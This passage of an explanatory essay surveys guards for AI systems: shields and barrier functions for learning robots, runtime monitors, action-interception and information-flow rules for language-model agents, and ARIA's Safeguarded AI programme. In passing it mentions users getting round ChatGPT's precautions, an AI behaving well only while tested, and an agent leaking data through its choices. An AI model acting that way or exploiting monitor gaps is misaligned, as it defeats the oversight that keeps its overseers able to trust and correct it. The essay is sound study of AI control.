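For example, if the robot is at speed 4 with five free squares, braking leaves it at speed 3 with two. The second state drops out in round 2, so the first drops out in round 3.

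A shield is a guard that blocks every action leading out of the safe states. At speed 3 with six free squares, it blocks acceleration and allows the other two actions, because accelerating would leave the robot at speed 4 with two free squares. At the same speed with five free squares, it allows only braking. Every safe state has at least one action that leads to another safe state, because the calculation removed any state that didn't. The shield therefore always allows at least one action, and a robot that starts in a safe state never crashes, whether its driver is a trained network, an untrained one or a random-number generator.

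For a long corridor and a fast robot, a formula can replace the table. A robot that brakes from speed v moves v − 1 squares, then v − 2, and so on, which makes v(v − 1)/2 squares in all. If d is the number of free squares, the state is safe when

B = d − v(v − 1)/2

is zero or more. Braking uses up v − 1 free squares and shortens the remaining stopping distance by the same amount, so B stays the same and the robot stays safe. Engineers call such a formula a barrier function. Finding one can be hard, but checking it here takes one line of algebra, and it covers every speed and every length of corridor.

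In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues put shields around programs that learn from rewards. Their shields depend on the specification, a simplified model of the surroundings, and the learner's inputs and outputs, but not on how the learner works. In most of their experiments, the shielded programs also learned better. The main drawback is that somebody has to supply the model. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) also notes that the guarantee lasts only while the shield is in use, because a trained program may still choose unsafe actions.

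If other things move, the calculation becomes a game against the surroundings. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a state as safe if the robot has a strategy that keeps it in safe states whatever the surroundings do. The strategy must therefore work even if a forklift that might cross the robot's path does so at the worst possible moment. With several forklifts, there may be too many states to work through in advance, so online shielding calculates the risk of only the next available actions, in the time between two decisions.

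On a slippery floor, a shield may have to allow some risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this in a small grid world with an icy path beside lava. For each action, the software calculates the lowest achievable probability of ever ending up in the lava afterwards, and it blocks the action if that probability is above a limit, such as 1%. The limit applies to each action separately, so the risk can add up over a journey. Suppose a shortcut along the edge carries a 1% risk each time, and the robot can stay well away from the lava afterwards. The shield allows the shortcut every time, but a robot that takes it 100 times has a 63% chance of ending up in the lava.

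### Checking that the world still fits the model

The shield's model is part of the trusted base, and it can become false while the robot is moving. On a wet floor, for instance, braking might have no effect. Nathan Fulton and André Platzer's *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018) addresses this with a monitor that runs alongside the controller. The monitor confirms that the proof permits each action, and it also compares each new observation with the model's prediction. If the robot brakes at speed 3 and is still moving at speed 3 on the next turn, the model is wrong and the proof no longer applies.

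Fulton and Platzer's theorem guarantees safety as long as the observations fit the model. When the observations stop fitting, the learning program stops optimizing for efficiency and tries to return to conditions that the model describes. Fulton and Platzer tried this in a simple simulation of a car's cruise control.

The monitor's warning may come too late. At speed 3 with three free squares, the robot is safe only if its brakes work. If they fail once, then by the time the monitor reports the problem, the robot has moved three squares and is against the wall, still at speed 3. The engineers could prepare for one such failure by including it in the model. Stopping from speed 3 would then take up to six squares instead of three, so the shield would slow the robot earlier, even on dry floors. The monitor also depends on its sensors. A speedometer that counts wheel turns would read zero while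 the robot slid on locked wheels.

In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Fulton and Platzer let the program start with several models, such as one for a dry floor and one for a wet floor. The program takes only actions that are safe according to every model still in use, and it discards a model when an observation contradicts it. The robot would start cautiously and speed up once its first normal stop ruled out the wet-floor model. The guarantee now requires only that one of the models be correct throughout. If the floor were dry at first and wet further on, neither model would describe it.

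### Limits on what a language model can do

No short program can tell harmful text from harmless text in general. But an agent built on a language model acts mostly through tools, which are ordinary programs that send email, make payments or change files. In many designs from 2025 and 2026, the model can only request an action, which separate code then carries out or blocks.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, oversees Autonomous Action Runtime Management, a standard for such code. According to Airia (2026), a company that sells a conforming product, the code must intercept every action before it happens and make one of five decisions: allow, deny, modify, defer or "step up", which usually means asking for stronger authorisation. The code also signs a record of each decision for auditors. Fewer than ten platforms conformed in August 2026. Conformance shows that a product applies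 the customer's rules to every action, but those rules may be poor.

For example, a customer might forbid any payment above £50, but an agent could make a hundred payments of £50 without breaking this rule. A better guard keeps a running total s for the day and allows a payment p only if s + p is at most £200. The total then stays within £200 whatever the model outputs, for the same reason that the room with the thermostat stays within 25 degrees. The agent could still spend the £200 on something useless.

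Other rules control where information may go. Each file carries a list of the people who may see it, and anything the agent derives from several files may go only to people on every file's list. Suppose the owner and her accountant may see her bank statement, and both of them and her colleagues may see her calendar. A summary that draws on both files may go to the accountant but not to the colleagues. The code that sends email compares the recipients with the list of people who may see the summary, so it can enforce the rule without interpreting the summary itself.

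Language models make this awkward because they mix together everything they read. Once a model has read the bank statement, any later sentence might depend on it, so the code has to restrict everything the model writes from then on, even a message telling a colleague when a meeting starts. Some designs therefore use two models. One sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program, while the other reads the documents but has no tools. Ordinary code runs the plan and keeps track of the lists. The documents then cannot change the plan, which helps if a stranger wrote them, but this also rules out tasks in which the next step depends on a document's contents, unless a person approves that step.

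An agent's choices can also reveal private information. If it books a meeting at three when the bank balance is high and at four when the balance is low, the meeting time reveals something about the balance. The restrictions have to cover such choices as well as text, just as the seL4 team had to prove secrecy separately.

Guards can also sit below the whole agent. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) describes a system that keeps an assistant's personal data in a protected virtual machine. A hypervisor, a layer of software below the operating system, separates this machine from the rest of the phone. Google designed the system to protect the data even if an attacker controls the entire operating system. As with seL4, the assistant could still misuse data it is allowed to read.

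Developers have usually tested these guards rather than proved them correct, but proofs are becoming practical. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Even with a perfect guard of this kind, the assistant could give false medical advice or send a cruel message to someone it has permission to write to, because rules about recipients or totals don't cover what the words mean.

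### From a corridor to the world

Some researchers want guards that cover everything a powerful AI might do to the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general scheme. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Stuart Russell. They call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. For the robot, the world model describes how speeds and free squares change, the specification is that it must never hit the wall, and the verifier is the table or the barrier function.

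The guarantee may be a proof that covers every input, or an upper limit on the probability of harm. If neither is possible, Dalrymple and colleagues would accept an estimate of that limit that becomes reliable with enough computing time.

They require the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. The model also has to handle cases where nobody knows the probabilities. An electricity grid operator may know from records that a certain cable fails in one winter out of 50, but not how likely a new kind of cyberattack is. The model would then contain a range of probabilities for the attack, and the guarantee would have to hold for all of them. The specification should reflect how much risk society is willing to accept, ideally after public deliberation.

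Dalrymple and colleagues' main argument is that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence. Evaluators examined ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. A car that drives a million miles without trouble may do worse once other drivers get used to it and drive more aggressively around it. A capable AI might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. They compare the present state of AI to early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade as engineers came to understand the theory.

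Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had made a stricter demand in *Provably safe systems*, that critical machines refuse any action without a proof of its safety. An untrusted AI would propose an action and supply the proof, and a small trusted checker would verify the proof before the machine acted.

But the proof cannot make the result more certain than the world model. Suppose the verifier proves that, according to the model, the chance of harm is at most one in a million, and suppose there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters. The overall chance of harm is then at most

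0.01 + 0.000001,

or about 1%. Better proofs would reduce only the second number. To reduce the first, somebody has to collect evidence about the world.

### An order for DNA

The DNA synthesis machines that Tegmark and Omohundro propose are a hard test of the scheme. Suppose a laboratory orders a strand of 1,000 letters. DNA has four letters, so there are 4¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10⁶⁰²) possible strands, too many to check in advance. The machine needs a proof that this particular strand is harmless.

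One possible specification is that the strand must match nothing on a list of known dangerous sequences. A program can check this quickly, and programmers can prove the program correct. But the proof would cover only whether the strand's letters match the list, and the list can contain only sequences that biologists already know to be dangerous.

The specification people want is that the strand will harm nobody. Proving this would require a world model that predicts what a cell makes from the strand, how the resulting molecules fold and interact, and what they do in a human body. These effects depend on the cell type and on the person's health and immune system. They also depend on what the buyer does with the strand, so the model would have to cover human behaviour too.

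In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) estimates that this would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He maintains a popular tool for testing software and supports formal verification in general. He points out that biologists had not identified about 40% of the RNA in humans, and had only recently found some in the gut that assembles into structures with no known function, so nobody can prove that a new strand will not interfere with an undiscovered process.

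A sound verifier could reject every strand it cannot prove harmless. It might approve a few that laboratories have handled for decades, although the evidence for those would be experience, not deduction. It would reject almost everything else, including most of what researchers need, because they often order strands nobody has studied.

The engineers could instead prove that the machine makes a strand only if an authorised reviewer has signed the order. This requires a model of the machine's software, its hardware and the reviewer's secret key, but no biology. The methods that worked for seL4 and Signal could handle much of the proof. The theorem would ensure that a responsible person makes the decision, but that person could still misjudge the strand.

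### The dispute over world models

Andrew Dickson made the general case against such proofs in 2024. He argued that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules for deriving what will happen. Even with complete rules, a prediction needs data about the starting conditions, and nobody can measure a human body or a city precisely enough. If small errors double every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends accurate prediction by only about ten days. A proof that harm won't occur is also only about a model of the world, and may not hold in the world itself.

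Hatfield-Dodds likewise thinks that a world model only moves the problem, because its designers still have to convince everyone else that it matches reality closely enough. He would rather they listed the possible threats and asked directly why each would or would not be a problem.

Omohundro replied to Dickson that the rules do exist. The Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together account for everything in ordinary human experience, and each branch of engineering has its own exact models and design rules. Other participants answered that knowing the basic laws doesn't mean being able to calculate with them. The supercomputers of 2024 could not derive even an oxygen nucleus from the theory of quarks. Engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and fluids, check them by experiment, and build in large margins for what the approximations leave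 out.

His better reply is that people can design systems that can be verified. They can build a lock whose behaviour is easy to model despite the complexity of nature, just as they can write a program together with its proof despite the halting problem. Omohundro wants software, cryptography and hardware that provably withstand attacks by AI, including chips that enforce limits on how much computing power an AI can use. He explained that he was not trying to prove that a brain-like AI would always behave safely.

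There is good evidence that this can work for software. Nora Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) describes HACMS, a programme that the American defence research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. The programme produced verified flight-control software, including some for a manned helicopter, that expert attackers could not break.

Omohundro's reply works for the DNA machine, which people can redesign, but not for the person the DNA might harm. The same difficulty arises even between computers. Programmers can prove that a program protects its own data, but they would need a model of every server it might contact to prove that its ordinary requests will never trigger an unknown fault in somebody else's server.

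An incomplete model can still be useful. Bridge engineers ignore most of what happens inside a steel beam and make the beam several times stronger than the calculation requires. A model's omissions matter more when an AI uses it to search for the best plan. Suppose a model of an electricity grid omits how hot the transformers get. The cheapest plan that the model approves may well overheat them, because keeping them cool costs money. A human operator might never think of that plan, but a thorough search for the cheapest one will find it. A monitor like Fulton and Platzer's could help if the model included temperatures and the transformers had thermometers, but it cannot check a quantity that the model leaves out.

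Hatfield-Dodds also objects that networks with billions of weights are far too large to verify, but a guard does not require verifying the network. His objection about world models is harder to answer. The best reply is that a written model lets other people examine and dispute its assumptions, and can be used to check millions of different actions. A list of threats covers only those somebody thought of, but a model has the same weakness if its designers left out the mechanism that causes the harm.

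### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to build such a system is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, designed it. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposed a "gatekeeper". General-purpose AI would help experts write a world model and a specification, search for proofs, and train a controller that is easy to verify. A formally verified checker would confirm the proofs.

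Dalrymple wanted to show by the end of the programme that such a system could outperform existing operations and be more robust in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid or managing supply chains. He hoped that success would help persuade countries and companies to use the most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. He thought they might agree if the necessary research took less than 15 years and the guarded systems delivered more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime.

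*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) announced in April that nine teams would work on applications. Seven months later, ARIA cancelled an £18 million award for the machine-learning part. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, so they would soon have many of the abilities a dedicated team would have developed. He suggested a verified firewall for power grids and water systems as a first demonstration.

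In 2026, ARIA also dropped the next round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the programme had relied on the possibility that companies would not make high-risk AI openly available, and that events had ruled this out. Ammann, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, became director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In her revised plan of May 2026, in *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann adds that an international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by giving AI agents better tools for modelling and proof.

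Others in the field moved in the same direction. In late 2025, the newsletter "Progress in GSAI" (guaranteed safe AI) changed its name to *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025).

By late 2026, ARIA had awarded £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. ARIA's teams work in eight-week cycles, and an outside group attacks what they build. Galois, a formal-methods company, is using ARIA's money to develop a benchmark for how well AI reasons formally about code. Several theory projects listed in ARIA's *Funded projects* have closed, including one that Kosoy led.

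The drug supply chain team came closest to the original plan. It interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of how supplies move, and began working with companies to test its tools. But ARIA had not yet shown a gatekeeper running a physical operation better than its existing managers. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann still hopes to certify systems that combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. ARIA attributed the change to the speed of AI progress and the state of international politics. It did not cite the failure of any world model, so whether models of power grids or supply chains can be good enough remains an open question.
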